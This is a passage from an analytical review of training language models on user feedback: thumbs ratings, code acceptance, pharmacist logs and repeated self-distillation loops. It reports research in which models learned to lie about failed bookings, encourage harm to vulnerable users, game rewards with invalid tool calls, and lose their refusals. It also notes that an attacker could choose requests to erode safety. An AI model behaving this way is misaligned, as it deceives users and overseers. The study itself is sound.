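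In *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) give users' reactions a larger role in the problem. They interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for The New York Times, and report that teams at the company blamed the problem on giving too much weight to exchanges that users had liked.

The new thumbs reward is unlikely to be the whole explanation. OpenAI went back to a version from late March that didn't have this reward, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, had described "the last couple of" updates as too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the March version was one of those updates, and that OpenAI kept it because it was better at maths, science and coding. Thumbs may have influenced that version in other ways, since OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, describes them as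 a signal the company already used to shape its models' behaviour. Training the same model without the new reward would settle the matter, but neither of OpenAI's statements includes that experiment.

OpenAI's automated evaluations of the update looked good before release, but none of the evaluations required for release measured sycophancy. Users in a small live test also liked the model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because the evaluation and live test results were positive.

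The live test was a weak check because it measured much the same thing that training had rewarded. OpenAI lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns among the results it examines in such tests. If people reward flattery during training, a test that counts their approval will probably favour flattery too. Meta's live test had the same weakness, but its researchers also read the answers and counted the goodbyes in them.

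In its first statement, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That may not be enough if the company measures satisfaction by whether people return, because people can return often to a chatbot that gives them bad advice. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that users in the live test were more likely to come back daily to the sycophantic version than to the alternatives.

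The company also said that problems with honesty, reliability or personality could now block a release even when live tests looked good. It added tests for sycophancy, promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, and proposed an early trial for volunteers. GPT-5, which became the default model in August 2025, was less validating. Psychiatrists at Stanford found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems. But in October, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

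### Manipulation learned from simulated users

Five months before the GPT-4o update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had shown in simulation how much worse the problem could become. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, they trained Llama 3 8B on thumbs up and down from users played by other language models. In each round, the latest version of the model talked to these users and was then trained on their ratings with KTO, an earlier method than DRO for learning from single answers.

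The researchers built four settings in which a harmful answer could earn approval:

| Setting | What simulated users rewarded | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | Support for something harmful they wanted to do | To encourage drug use, theft or violence |
| Booking a ticket, with a tool that fails | Hearing that the booking went through | To lie about it, or talk the user out of booking |
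| Advice on a risky first step, such as smoking | A good experience after taking the step | To leave out the drawbacks |
| Political questions | Agreement | To endorse even extreme views |

Llama had gone through safety training and behaved well in nearly all these situations at the start, but the harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. Larger models, up to Gemma 2 27B, showed the same pattern.

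Most real people would object to some of these answers, so Williams and colleagues also ran the therapy setting with a mixed population. When only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise them and gave normal advice to everyone else. This strategy scores best under the training objective. Suppose the 2% approve only of harmful answers and the other 98% only of good ones. A model that always gives good advice gets 98% approval, one that always gives harmful advice gets 2%, and one that adapts to the user gets 100%. In a live test, the adaptive model would therefore look slightly better than the one that always gives good advice.

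The model could distinguish vulnerable users because each conversation came with a description of the user's character, which described vulnerable users as gullible or overdependent. The result held even without those explicit cues. A deployed chatbot with a memory of past conversations may have similar information. Paid annotators usually give the model no such clues, so they are harder to target individually.

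Two standard remedies worked poorly. Mixing in ordinary safety data, up to 75% of the total, barely reduced the harmful behaviour, though it improved scores on tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Having GPT-4o mini remove harmful conversations before training often helped, but in the booking setting the model stopped lying and instead discouraged people from travelling, for example by mentioning the weather, which GPT-4o mini was less likely to flag as harmful.

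The standard tests missed the misbehavior because they included few situations like those where the model had learned it. When 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained model's scores matched the original's. Williams and colleagues recommend inspecting conversations from the training data, which only the developer can do. Reading the model's reasoning would be less reliable. When the researchers asked the model to reason before answering, it nearly always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being, although they had never trained it on written reasoning.

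These experiments show what training does when some users reward harm, but they can't show how many such users exist, because the researchers wrote the instructions that made the simulated users exploitable. They also call the setup for risky advice unrealistic. Estimates of how many people are vulnerable vary widely. OpenAI found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users in a sample taken after GPT-5's release, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. At ChatGPT's size, that would be about 560,000 people. Mental health professionals told the reporters that OpenAI may be understating the risk, because people prone to delusional thinking are among the most vulnerable, and studies suggest they could make up 5% to 15% of the population. Not all of these people would reward a harmful answer, but in the simulations, the targeting of vulnerable users showed little sign of weakening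 as that group shrank.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) later proved that training increases sycophancy if sycophantic answers are over-represented among the starting model's highest-scoring answers. This can happen even if they score worse on average. As an invented example, suppose a model agrees with a user's false claim 30% of the time. A third of the agreeing answers are charming and score 1, the rest are clumsy and score 0, and every honest correction scores 0.5. Agreeing answers then average only 0.33, but if training picks the best of four answers, it picks an agreeing one about 35% of the time, and with the best of sixteen, about 81%. Training with a reward model that scores honesty higher on average can therefore still increase flattery, especially under strong optimisation. The paper also reported that measuring this imbalance beforehand predicted which way behaviour would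 drift, so developers could use it as a warning before training.

### Accepted and rejected code

Code suggestions are a more promising case because programmers can inspect, run and delete them. Cursor's Tab model handles over 400 million requests a day and learns from whether users accept its suggestions. In September 2025, Jackson and colleagues reported that a new version made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and that users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

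These figures imply that the total number of accepted suggestions hardly changed, since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. The benefit is fewer interruptions. Suppose users accepted 30% of the old version's suggestions, which is roughly the rate that *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (2026) reports for JetBrains, another maker of programming tools. For every 100 suggestions the old version showed, users would have accepted 30 and rejected 70. The new version would show 79, of which users would accept about 30 and reject about 49, or 30% fewer rejections.

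An older approach is to leave the model unchanged and train a separate filter to hide suggestions that users will probably reject. GitHub Copilot had such a filter in 2022, based on 11 features such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. Cursor preferred to change the model itself so that it would produce fewer bad suggestions.

Cursor needs fresh data because it trains its model with a policy gradient, which requires suggestions from the current model. A filter could learn from any log of accepted and rejected suggestions, at least while the model behind it stays the same. Cursor could correct for small changes to the model with importance weights, but it chose to release each new version and observe how users respond.

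Acceptance is still an imperfect measure of quality. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* cites research showing that programmers often accept a suggestion and postpone checking it. Cursor therefore also tracks what happens later with Composer, its coding agent. In live tests of Composer 1.5, Jackson and colleagues found that the agent's edits remained in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and responses were 10.3% faster. The gains are modest, and Cursor gives no margins of error, but these measures are closer to what users want from the product than a heart reaction is.

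Composer's training loop takes about five hours. In that time, Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version, turns their reactions into rewards, updates the model, runs its tests and releases the result. Jackson and colleagues say that even with fresh data the signal is noisy and requires large batches. They expect that older data would make learning harder and increase the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps. The goodbyes at Meta are a plausible example of that risk, because the classifier's training data came from before the model began to overuse them.

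Fresh data didn't prevent reward hacking at Cursor. Besides asking unnecessary clarifying questions, Composer learned to make invalid tool calls (commands to read a file or run a program) on tasks where it was likely to fail. Cursor had been discarding examples with invalid calls, so the model could avoid a negative reward by making one. Swaminathan and Joachims had identified the same weakness in logged data with negative rewards. Cursor fixed this by keeping the invalid calls and counting them as failures.

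Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes such hacks easier to catch, because real users who are trying to get work done will complain. This is convincing when users can see the failure, but less so for the clarifying questions, which Cursor noticed by monitoring how often Composer edited code. Relying on complaints also wouldn't have helped the simulated customers who didn't know their bookings had failed.

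Cursor still uses other forms of training alongside user feedback. For Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, it used 25 times as many artificial tasks as for Composer 2. In one kind, the model has to rebuild a feature deleted from a working program, and the program's existing tests supply the reward. This produced new kinds of reward hacking, even though no user was involved.

### Learning from what pharmacists asked next

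Some logs record an expert's behaviour as well as a user's. In *Grounded in Reality*, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025) used conversations in which pharmacists asked people about their symptoms before recommending a medicine. They wanted a model to learn which question to ask next and when to stop.

Learn-to-Ask cuts each conversation at some point and derives a reward from what followed. Suppose someone says they have a cold and a bad cough. Later in the log, the pharmacist learns that there is no fever and that the cough produces yellow phlegm. A language model lists these facts as the targets. The model in training receives only the opening message and writes its own question. A question about fever or phlegm scores 1, a relevant but less precise one scores 0.5, and an irrelevant one scores 0. If the pharmacist learned nothing more after the cut, the right decision is to stop asking questions.

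The full reward is

$$R=R_s\,(1+\beta R_a)+\Omega,$$

where $R_s$ is 1 if the decision to continue or stop was right and 0 otherwise, $R_a$ is the score for the question, $\beta$ sets how much the question matters, and $\Omega$ rewards the correct format. Because $R_s$ multiplies the rest, a good question earns nothing if the pharmacist would already have stopped.

This design avoids much of the off-policy problem because the model writes several new questions at each point in the old conversations, and a grader can score any of them against the list of targets. Kreutzer and colleagues had the same advantage when they scored new translations against a shopper's query. However, each conversation still continues from the pharmacist's question, so the data don't show how a patient would have answered the model's.

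Wei and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on 1,600 conversations and tested it on 400 others:

| Method | Questions that hit a target | Correct decisions to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 13% | 16% |
| Imitating the pharmacist's next message | 8% | 74% |
| DPO | 5% | 36% |
| Learn-to-Ask | 41% | 93% |

Imitation taught the model when to stop but made its questions worse, possibly because it had to reproduce one question when several would have been equally good. The comparison with DPO is less informative because the rejected answers were deliberately irrelevant, so the model had little to learn from them. The tests also use the same targets and the same kind of grader as the reward, which favours Learn-to-Ask. They show that the model learned to follow the pharmacists' line of questioning, which doesn't necessarily mean it reaches the right recommendation.

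The researchers anticipated two ways a model could exploit the reward. Pharmacists ask nearly everyone about allergies or pregnancy, so a model could score well by asking the same questions regardless of the symptoms. They therefore recommend removing targets that appear in most conversations. A model could also ask many questions at once to raise its chance of hitting a target, so $\Omega$ gives full credit only for a single question.

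Alibaba then deployed a 32-billion-parameter model, trained on over 100 times as much data, in a service that recommends non-prescription medicines to thousands of users a day. In a four-week live test, the model gathered complete information in 93% of cases, and 88% of its questions were good. Its conversations led to a purchase 1.87 times as often as those in a parallel service run by humans.

The evidence doesn't fully support Wei and colleagues' description of this as better than human performance. The comparison with humans uses historical data from a different service, whose customers may have had different needs. The live test included a control group that used the previous model, but Wei and colleagues don't report that group's results. Purchases are also an imperfect measure of how well the service helps people, because someone who should see a doctor is better served by a conversation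 that ends without a purchase. The test does show that a model trained entirely on old conversations could work in a live service for four weeks, which is useful evidence for offline training.

Human judgement is still important in this system. The pharmacists' questions act as expert labels, although nobody wrote them for that purpose. People also check small sets of examples, which the developers use to adjust the instructions for extracting targets and grading questions. In the live service, experts keep adding difficult cases to these sets.

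### Judgement, freshness and human labels

The cases differ in whether the person giving feedback could judge the outcome, how fresh the data were, and which human labels remained:

| Case | Could the person judge the outcome? | How fresh were the data? | Human input besides the reactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tab | Mostly, though some check the code later | Up to two hours old | Chosen reward values |
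| Composer | Partly, once they use the code | About five hours old | Chosen rewards and tests before release |
| Meta's chatbot | Tone yes, accuracy often not | New answers, old reactions | Annotated helpfulness and safety data |
| ChatGPT, April 2025 | Often not, especially with personal advice | New answers, thumbs of unknown age | Other reward signals and expert testers |
| Medicine assistant | The pharmacist could, the patient much less | New questions, old conversations | Expert-checked examples |
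| Simulated users | No, by design | New in every round | Safety training of the starting model |

The starting models also carry the effects of earlier human labelling in every case.

Whether the training data was fresh doesn't explain which systems succeeded. Williams and colleagues collected new conversations in every round, and their model still became manipulative, while Alibaba's model learned from old conversations and apparently worked well. Fresh data keeps the reward signal accurate for the current model's answers, which matters a great deal for Tab. But if users approve of flattery, a more accurate signal still rewards it.

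Whether users can judge the outcome seems to matter more. Programmers eventually find out if code doesn't work, and pharmacists know which symptoms are relevant. A person who asks whether to stop taking a medicine may not notice the effects of a bad answer for months, and may never connect them to the answer. These are only six cases, and they differ in many other ways, so the pattern is suggestive at best. But it also fits details within the cases, such as the lies about bookings, which worked only because users couldn't see the error.

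Human labels matter most where users are poor judges. At Meta, annotators' judgements limited how far the model could move towards pleasing people, and OpenAI believes its sycophancy problem arose when a signal with the same role lost influence. Removing such signals would save money but also remove that limit. In *Towards AI Search Paradigm*, Li, Cai and colleagues (2025) describe a method for Baidu's AI search that they say eliminates the need for extensive annotation. It combines likes, dislikes, page views and clicks into a single score, with no separate measure of accuracy or safety. Search users can judge whether an answer is convenient, but they are less able to judge whether it is true, since people usually search for what they don't already know.

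Coding may also become harder to judge as agents take on longer tasks. Composer's users currently react within an hour of an edit. Jackson and colleagues expect future agents to work for several hours between messages, which would make feedback rarer but clearer, because users would evaluate a finished result. But the feedback would be clearer only if users examined that result. Someone who returns to thousands of lines of new code may check only that the program runs, and would then reward the agent equally for avoiding errors and for hiding them.

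## Does training stay stable over repeated rounds?

Once a product trains on its own logs, each update changes the next training set, because users react differently to the new model's answers. If Meta had retrained its chatbot on hearts collected after it began saying goodbye too often, the retraining could have corrected the habit if users ignored the unwanted farewells, but would have strengthened it if they kept sending hearts.

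### How accepted errors multiply

Suppose an assistant books tickets, and its developers train each new version to imitate the answers that drew thanks. At first 50% of its attempts succeed and 45% fail obviously. In the other 5% the booking fails but the assistant reports success. Users never thank it for an obvious failure. They thank it for 50% of real successes and 60% of hidden failures, perhaps because a false report mentions no complications. If each version exactly reproduces the mix of accepted answers, this happens:

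| Updates so far | Real successes | Hidden failures | Obvious failures | Answers that draw thanks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 5.0% | 45.0% | 28.0% |
| 1 | 89.3% | 10.7% | 0% | 51.1% |
| 2 | 87.4% | 12.6% | 0% | 51.3% |
| 10 | 61.8% | 38.2% | 0% | 53.8% |
| 20 | 20.7% | 79.3% | 0% | 57.9% |

The first update looks like a triumph because it removes the obvious failures. After that, the ratio of hidden failures $h$ to real successes $s$ grows by the same factor every time:

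$$\frac{h_{t+1}}{s_{t+1}}=\frac{0.6}{0.5}\cdot\frac{h_t}{s_t}.$$

Users thank the assistant for a growing share of its answers even as it gets worse. If they thanked it for only 40% of hidden failures, the factor would be 0.8 and the errors would gradually disappear. The filter that selects what to learn from must therefore accept every common kind of failure less often than it accepts real successes, but it doesn't have to be perfect.

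### When a loop settles

Feedback loops don't have to run away. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, studies models whose predictions influence the outcomes they are later trained on. A video platform, for instance, promotes videos that it expects people to watch for a long time, which increases their viewing time. In the simplest case, the predicted score $f_t$ of a video changes as

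$$f_{t+1}=\frac{s+\beta f_t}{1+\delta}.$$

Here $s$ is the stable signal, the part of the outcome that doesn't depend on the model, such as the video's quality. The feedback strength $\beta$ measures how much the last prediction influences the new outcome, and $\delta$ is a penalty on large predictions. With $s=1$, $\beta=0.5$ and no penalty, a score that starts at 0 goes to 1, 1.5 and 1.75, and settles at 2. With $\beta=1.2$ and no penalty, the score grows without limit, but a penalty of $\delta=0.5$ makes it settle at about 3.3. In general, the score settles when $|\beta|$ is less than $1+\delta$.

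This weighs against predictions of inevitable collapse, but a stable loop can still rank videos wrongly. Each video's score settles at $s/(1+\delta-\beta)$, where $s$ is its signal, $\delta$ the penalty and $\beta$ the feedback strength. If feedback strength differs between videos, a worse video can end up with a higher score. With no penalty, a video with a signal of 1 and a feedback strength of 0.2 ends at 1.25, while a worse one with a signal of 0.8 and a feedback strength of 0.5 ends at 1.6. For a chatbot, the stable signal is whatever users respond to consistently, which could be flattery as easily as accuracy.

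### A year of nightly updates

Kongsilp tested a loop of this kind in 127 runs, some of them lasting 365 simulated days. The models were versions of Qwen3 with 0.6 or 1.7 billion parameters. Each day a model attempted 30 tasks, and a judge selected which attempts to train on. Each night the model was trained to imitate the accepted attempts and recent earlier ones. This training changed only a small set of added weights.

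Most runs used the smaller model and WebShop, a simulated shop in which the model has to find and buy a product that matches a request. Regular tests on held-out requests scored how well the purchases matched, from 0 to 100. The first experiment compared five ways of choosing what to learn:

| Who decided | Score on day 7 | Score on day 14 |
|---|---|---|
| The true outcome | 62 | 63 |
| The user's verdict, read without error | not given | 42 |
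| The model itself | 55 | 27 |
| The model itself, after hearing the user | 45 | 23 |
| Nobody (no training) | not given | 14 |

When the model judged its own work, it learned almost as fast as it did from the true outcome, then lost most of what it had gained. A longer experiment tested the self-judging model in five new runs where it also received user feedback. Their average score peaked at 52 around day 6, returned to its starting level of 15 by day 14, and ended the year at 5. The one run that learned from true outcomes for a year finished at 61. Three other designs for the added weights didn't prevent the decline, including two that froze older learning to protect it.

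The comparison has a confound. With every judge except the true outcome, the model got a second try after a rejected attempt, and a successful second try also became a DPO training pair. Some of the decline could come from those pairs.

The skill was also very narrow. Before training, the model bought something in 19% of the test tasks and ran out of steps in the rest. After two weeks of learning from true outcomes, it bought something in 99%, but the average quality of a purchase fell from 67 to 63. Nearly all the improvement came from learning to complete the purchase. A habit this simple may be unusually easy to learn from a few examples and to destroy.

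### Thanks for a failed attempt

Kongsilp then replaced self-judgement with a separate small model that read only the request and the user's reaction. This reader stayed fixed throughout a run, so the shopping model couldn't change how it was judged. With users who reacted plainly to each outcome, runs using a basic version of the reader averaged 40 on day 14, even though none had learned from more than seven attempts. Self-judging runs averaged 16, and runs using true outcomes averaged 62.

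Realistic users were harder to interpret. Kongsilp wrote a simulated shopper who might complain, settle for the wrong item, or give up politely. In one case the model bought nothing, and the shopper answered "thank you so much for trying to help me!" before leaving. A new version of the reader, trained on labels from Qwen3-32B, scored this as a complete success. Three of the five runs using this reader fell to between 0 and 3 after the first night and never recovered. At least 96% of the examples those three runs learned from were failures.

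The shopper's design makes such a mistake likely on the first night. The untrained model buys nothing in about 24 of a day's 30 tasks, and the shopper gives up in roughly 12 of those. This lenient reader mistook 16% of give-ups and polite complaints for success, so it would accept about two failures on the first night. The collapsed runs had accepted between one and three. Good attempts were also rare at that stage, so one or two failures could make up most of a night's training.

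Kongsilp next tested a stricter reader, which scored a reaction only if it first classified it as a clear verdict on the result. It counted just 1% of give-ups and polite complaints as acceptances, but it also recognised fewer plain acceptances (59%, down from 70%). Four of its five runs scored between 53 and 60 on day 14, close to the 63 reached with true outcomes. The fifth collapsed after learning from a single give-up on the first night. The test wasn't fully independent, because Kongsilp built the strict reader after seeing the lenient one fail, and its labelling guide included an example almost identical to the shopper's polite give-up.

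Across 97 two-week shopping runs, the share of failures among accepted attempts had a rank correlation of −0.81 with the final score. Part of this correlation is circular, because a model that has already collapsed produces only failures to learn from. The runs with true outcomes, which all accepted no failures and scored about 63, also strengthen the correlation. Without them, it is −0.61.

The first night is better evidence because all the models started at about the same level. Of the 20 runs that used one of the three readers, seven learned from a failure that night, and six of those ended between 0 and 3. Only one of the other 13 ended below 28, and it had never learned from anything.

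### Failures that the customer can't see

The shopper always knew whether the purchase was right. Kongsilp removed that advantage by using τ²-bench, a customer-service simulation in which the agent changes bookings and orders in a database. Gemini 3 Flash plays the customer and sees only the conversation, so it may thank the agent for a change that was never made.

Before any training, the strict reader accepted 34 of 292 conversations, and 20 of the 34 were failures. Customers' reactions were informative on retail tasks, where the reader accepted 50% of successes and 6% of failures. On airline tasks, it accepted 6% of successes and 30% of failures. One round of exact imitation would cut the ratio of successes to failures on airline tasks to a fifth of its starting value, by the same arithmetic as in the ticket example.

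Three runs of 30 days for each model and judge gave these average success rates:

| Model and judge | Airline | Retail | Telecom (never practised) | Accepted attempts that had succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, true outcome | 28% → 35% | 11% → 6% | 32% → 10% | 100% |
| 1.7B, strict reader | 25% → 2% | 11% → 3% | 33% → 8% | 20% |
| 0.6B, true outcome | 32% → 32% | 5% → 5% | 32% → 12% | 100% |
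| 0.6B, strict reader | 35% → 35% | 5% → 5% | 31% → 17% | 20% |

Four out of five attempts that the reader accepted were failures. It had usually understood the customers correctly, so a better reader wouldn't have solved the problem. The larger model's airline score fell sharply, while the smaller model's didn't change. Kongsilp attributes this difference to how little the smaller model learned, but it learned from 212 conversations in total and the larger one from 232, so the explanation looks incomplete. The tests were small, and changes of less than about 10 points could be noise.

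The experiments used only simulated users and models that were tiny by current standards, and the study had one author. Training also used imitation and DPO rather than a policy gradient, so the models were trained directly to copy failures that users had accepted. The exact speed of the collapses is therefore weak evidence about large commercial products. The problem of hidden failures is more likely to apply to such products, because no training method can recover information that the user never had.

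### Correct examples can fail too

Keeping failures out of the training data was not enough over longer periods. Kongsilp extended the strict reader's runs to 60 days, and the four that had done well fell to between 36 and 44 by day 30 and to between 9 and 22 by day 60. Only 2% to 10% of the attempts they learned from were failures. But because clear approval was rare, they learned from about two attempts a day, compared with 20 for the runs with true outcomes.

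Kongsilp leaves the cause open but doubts that scarcity alone explains it, since the basic reader's runs had even fewer examples and held their gains. But those runs lasted only two weeks, and the strict reader's runs also held their gains for that long. Repetition is a possible cause, because each night's training reused the latest 150 examples, one for each step of an attempt. At two attempts a day, 150 examples cover about three weeks, so the model saw much the same ones each night. Limiting a run with true outcomes to two examples a day would test this.

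Correct examples can also be unevenly spread across tasks. In the customer-service runs that used true outcomes for training, about three quarters of the examples came from airline tasks, where the models succeeded most often. The larger model improved on those tasks but lost most of its ability in telecom, which it was never trained on.

Ng and Dodgson (2026) show in *Success Can Still Fail* that the training objective matters even when a program verifies every example. They tested Qwen2.5-Coder, a 7-billion-parameter model, on deleting disposable files without damaging protected ones. In each round, they trained new added weights on top of the original model, using successful attempts from up to three recent rounds and a fixed set of 500 examples.

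They compared four objectives, starting from three different datasets. Two objectives weight each token's loss by the probability the model currently gives that token. If a token in a successful attempt has a probability of 0.10, this weighting reduces the push to make it more likely from 0.90 to 0.09, so the model learns less from unusual choices. Two objectives include a KL penalty for moving away from the original model.

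| Objective | Average success after round 6 | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | 3.2% | Stopped by round 8 for lack of successes |
| Imitation with a KL penalty | 3.0% | Stopped by round 8 for lack of successes |
| Probability weighting | 22.2% | Two of three runs reached round 10 |
| Probability weighting with a KL penalty | 61.5% | All runs reached round 10, averaging 92.3% |

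Imitation is the safest choice for a single run on a fixed log, but in this experiment it stopped producing enough successes to continue. The KL penalty alone didn't help either. When Ng and Dodgson trained new models on the examples behind the 22.2% result, using both weighting and a penalty, success rose to 66.8%, so a weak model's log can still be useful. The experiment covers one task with no users, so it can't show which objective would work best for chat.

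Ng and Dodgson also derive a sufficient condition for such a loop to settle:

$$(1-\rho)\,L_{\text{fit}}\,L_{\text{collect}}<1,$$

where $\rho$ is the share of training data that never changes, $L_{\text{fit}}$ limits how strongly the model responds to a change in its data, and $L_{\text{collect}}$ limits how strongly the next data responds to a change in the model. If the last two multiply to 1.25, the condition holds once fixed data makes up more than 20% of the total. This suggests a role for a small set of trusted human examples, although the condition rests on idealised assumptions, and a loop that settles may still settle on a bad model.

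### When the student becomes the next teacher

Repeating SDPO creates a second feedback loop. Because the student and the teacher are the same model, each update changes the teacher as well as the answers.

*ReSAIL* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured the result over three cycles, each of which collected new attempts and then made 30 updates. Qwen3 models carried out household tasks in the text simulation ALFWorld and crafted items in the game TextCraft. After each attempt, the model briefly summarized what had worked or gone wrong, and the teacher saw this summary in place of a user's message. The table shows the success rate of Qwen3-8B on unfamiliar household tasks, which was 57.0% before training. OEL is a similar method that generates fresh answers for every update, whereas this version of SDPO generates them once per cycle.

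| Method | Cycle 1 | Cycle 2 | Cycle 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDPO | 66.1% | 64.1% | 49.2% |
| SDPO with ReSAIL | 72.1% | 73.2% | 75.3% |
| OEL | 66.7% | 61.7% | 41.4% |
| OEL with ReSAIL | 70.8% | 73.4% | 78.4% |

Jin and colleagues suspected that the models were losing their ability to use the summaries, an ability the teacher needs. They tested this on Qwen3-4B with a fixed set of summaries and a partly improved version of OEL. With the summaries in its prompt, the model succeeded in 61.5% of tasks after the first cycle but only 44.8% after the third. Training had rewarded good behaviour without a summary, and the objective included nothing to preserve the model's ability to benefit from one.

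ReSAIL adds three changes. It trains mainly on the steps where the summary alters the teacher's predictions most (the top 5% on ALFWorld). It balances the loss so that attempts with many such steps don't dominate. And it adds a retention term,

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{student}}(\cdot\mid h,c)\,\big\|\,\pi_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot\mid h,c)\big),$$

where $h$ is the history of the task and $c$ is the summary. This term keeps the student's behaviour with a summary close to that of the teacher, which stays frozen for the whole cycle. With it, success with the fixed summaries rose from 58.9% after the first cycle to 70.3% after the third.

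The parts of ReSAIL act at different times, as these results for OEL and Qwen3-4B on unfamiliar household tasks show:

| Added to OEL | Cycle 1 | Cycle 2 | Cycle 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 47.1% | 46.1% | 38.5% |
| Selecting steps | 61.5% | 56.5% | 37.8% |
| Retention | 49.0% | 49.7% | 53.9% |
| All of ReSAIL | 57.3% | 63.5% | 67.2% |

Selecting steps gave the best result after one cycle but the worst after three. Retention barely helped at first but prevented the later decline. A simpler penalty, which kept the student close to the teacher when neither saw a summary, did almost as well as the full method (65.9% after the third cycle). Much of the benefit may therefore come from limiting how far each cycle moves the model, rather than from protecting its use of summaries.

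Jin and colleagues' margins of error reflect random variation in generating answers, not variation between training runs, so another run could give different results. The summaries also give the teacher more information than most user messages in a chat log would, because they draw on the whole attempt and its true outcome.

### Refusals that wear away

Repeated self-distillation can also damage behaviour that the feedback did not target. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang, 2026) describes an experiment that started with 20 harmful requests that Qwen3 14B and Phi-4 14B both refused or answered safely. The researchers gave the teacher an apparently harmless cue, such as "Excellent" or "I like Owls", and trained the student to match the teacher. After every update, the updated student became the new teacher.

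They then tested the models on SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 other unsafe requests. After training on answers that the teacher wrote with "Excellent" in its prompt, Qwen3 complied with 97% of the requests, up from 31%, and Phi-4 with 94%, up from 26%. With the same cue, compliance reached about half when the student wrote the answers, as in ordinary SDPO. A control cue with a request not to help did not have this effect.

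The result most relevant to user feedback came from a simulated user who was instructed to be positive and praised whatever the model wrote. Although the user praised refusals at first, Qwen3's compliance with improper requests rose from 31% to as much as 55% when it learned from its own answers. The instruction to be positive made the later stages worse, because the user kept praising the model after it began to comply. Real users' reactions would vary more, but some do praise compliance with improper requests.

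Harmless requests can also have this effect, though a random selection of them did not. Abdel Sadek and colleagues chose harmless requests whose updates would make unsafe answers more likely. When the models trained only on their own answers to these requests, compliance rose to 53% for Qwen3 and 70% for Phi-4. A developer is unlikely to assemble such a set by accident, but an attacker might try to.

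Abdel Sadek and colleagues suspect that the cue slightly changes the first few words of an answer, where much of safety training has its effect, and that repetition amplifies the change. Suppose a refusing model opens with a compliant phrase 1% of the time, and the cue raises the odds of that opening by 10%. If the teacher never changes, the student's odds also rise by 10%, to a probability of about 1.1%, and then stop rising. If each new student becomes the next teacher, 50 such steps multiply the odds by about 117, and the probability reaches 54%. Repetition can therefore make a small shift large, but this doesn't explain why the shift favours compliance, since the cues did not make the original models more compliant.

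Two control experiments support the idea that the moving teacher causes the rise in compliance. Compliance did not rise when the teacher stayed frozen at the original model, or when the model simply imitated the original teacher's safe answers. However, a frozen teacher can't pass on anything it might have learned in later rounds about using feedback.

These are worst-case results, because for each setting the researchers looked for the most unsafe checkpoint that still produced coherent text. A "round" was a single update on one request, and repeating 20 requests for dozens of passes is far more concentrated than training on a varied log. But the usual tests would not have revealed the problem, since maths and instruction-following scores held up. The effect grew with model size, up to the largest model tested, Qwen3 32B. Kleine Buening and colleagues also used a moving teacher and did not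 measure refusals.

### Are two rounds enough?

Results are more encouraging for SLIFT, which sorts feedback before learning from it. Li and colleagues split MemoryBench's training tasks in half. They trained Qwen3-8B on existing logs from the first half, had the updated model answer the second half, collected new simulated feedback on those answers, and trained it again. Every method in the comparison improved after both rounds, and SLIFT's lead grew.

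The test shows that the methods could learn from feedback on their own new answers, as a deployed loop requires, but it is weak evidence that they would keep improving. The three-cycle experiments by Jin and colleagues include twelve combinations of method, model and task set that use unmodified SDPO or OEL. In six of the twelve, success rose in both of the first two cycles. By the third cycle, five of those six had fallen below their first-cycle level, two of them by amounts within the noise. One of the clearest cases was OEL with Qwen3-8B on familiar household tasks, where success was 49.5% before training and 72.4%, 73.4% and 58.3% after the three cycles.

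*Self-Consolidating Language Models* (2026) gives a more extreme example from a different task, storing new information in a model's weights. One version's accuracy rose from 27.3% to 35.1% in the second round, then fell to 6.7% in the third. Another version reached its best accuracy in the fourth round, but by then only 5 of 100 sampled outputs were distinct, down from 82 in the second. This loss of variety leaves later rounds with few different outputs to choose from.

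Three rounds wouldn't always be enough to judge stability either. The strict reader's shopping runs appeared stable for 14 nights, and Ng and Dodgson saw plain imitation stop between rounds 6 and 8. Across studies, a round ranges from one update on one request to a full pass over thousands of conversations, so the number of rounds means little without the amount of training in each.

Two updates can be enough to estimate the strength of a simple feedback loop. In Hardt's model, each change in the predictions is $\beta/(1+\delta)$ times the previous one. If a score moves from 1.0 to 1.6 and then to 1.96, the changes are 0.6 and 0.36, so the factor is 0.6 and the score will settle at 2.5 if the factor stays the same. If the stable signal or the feedback strength changes between rounds, two updates can't identify either one. In the ticket example, the success rate rises by 39 points and then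 falls by 2, which isn't enough to predict that it will be 21% after twenty updates. Checking a sample of the accepted answers against the booking records would reveal the problem after the first update, when about 13% of the accepted answers are already failures.
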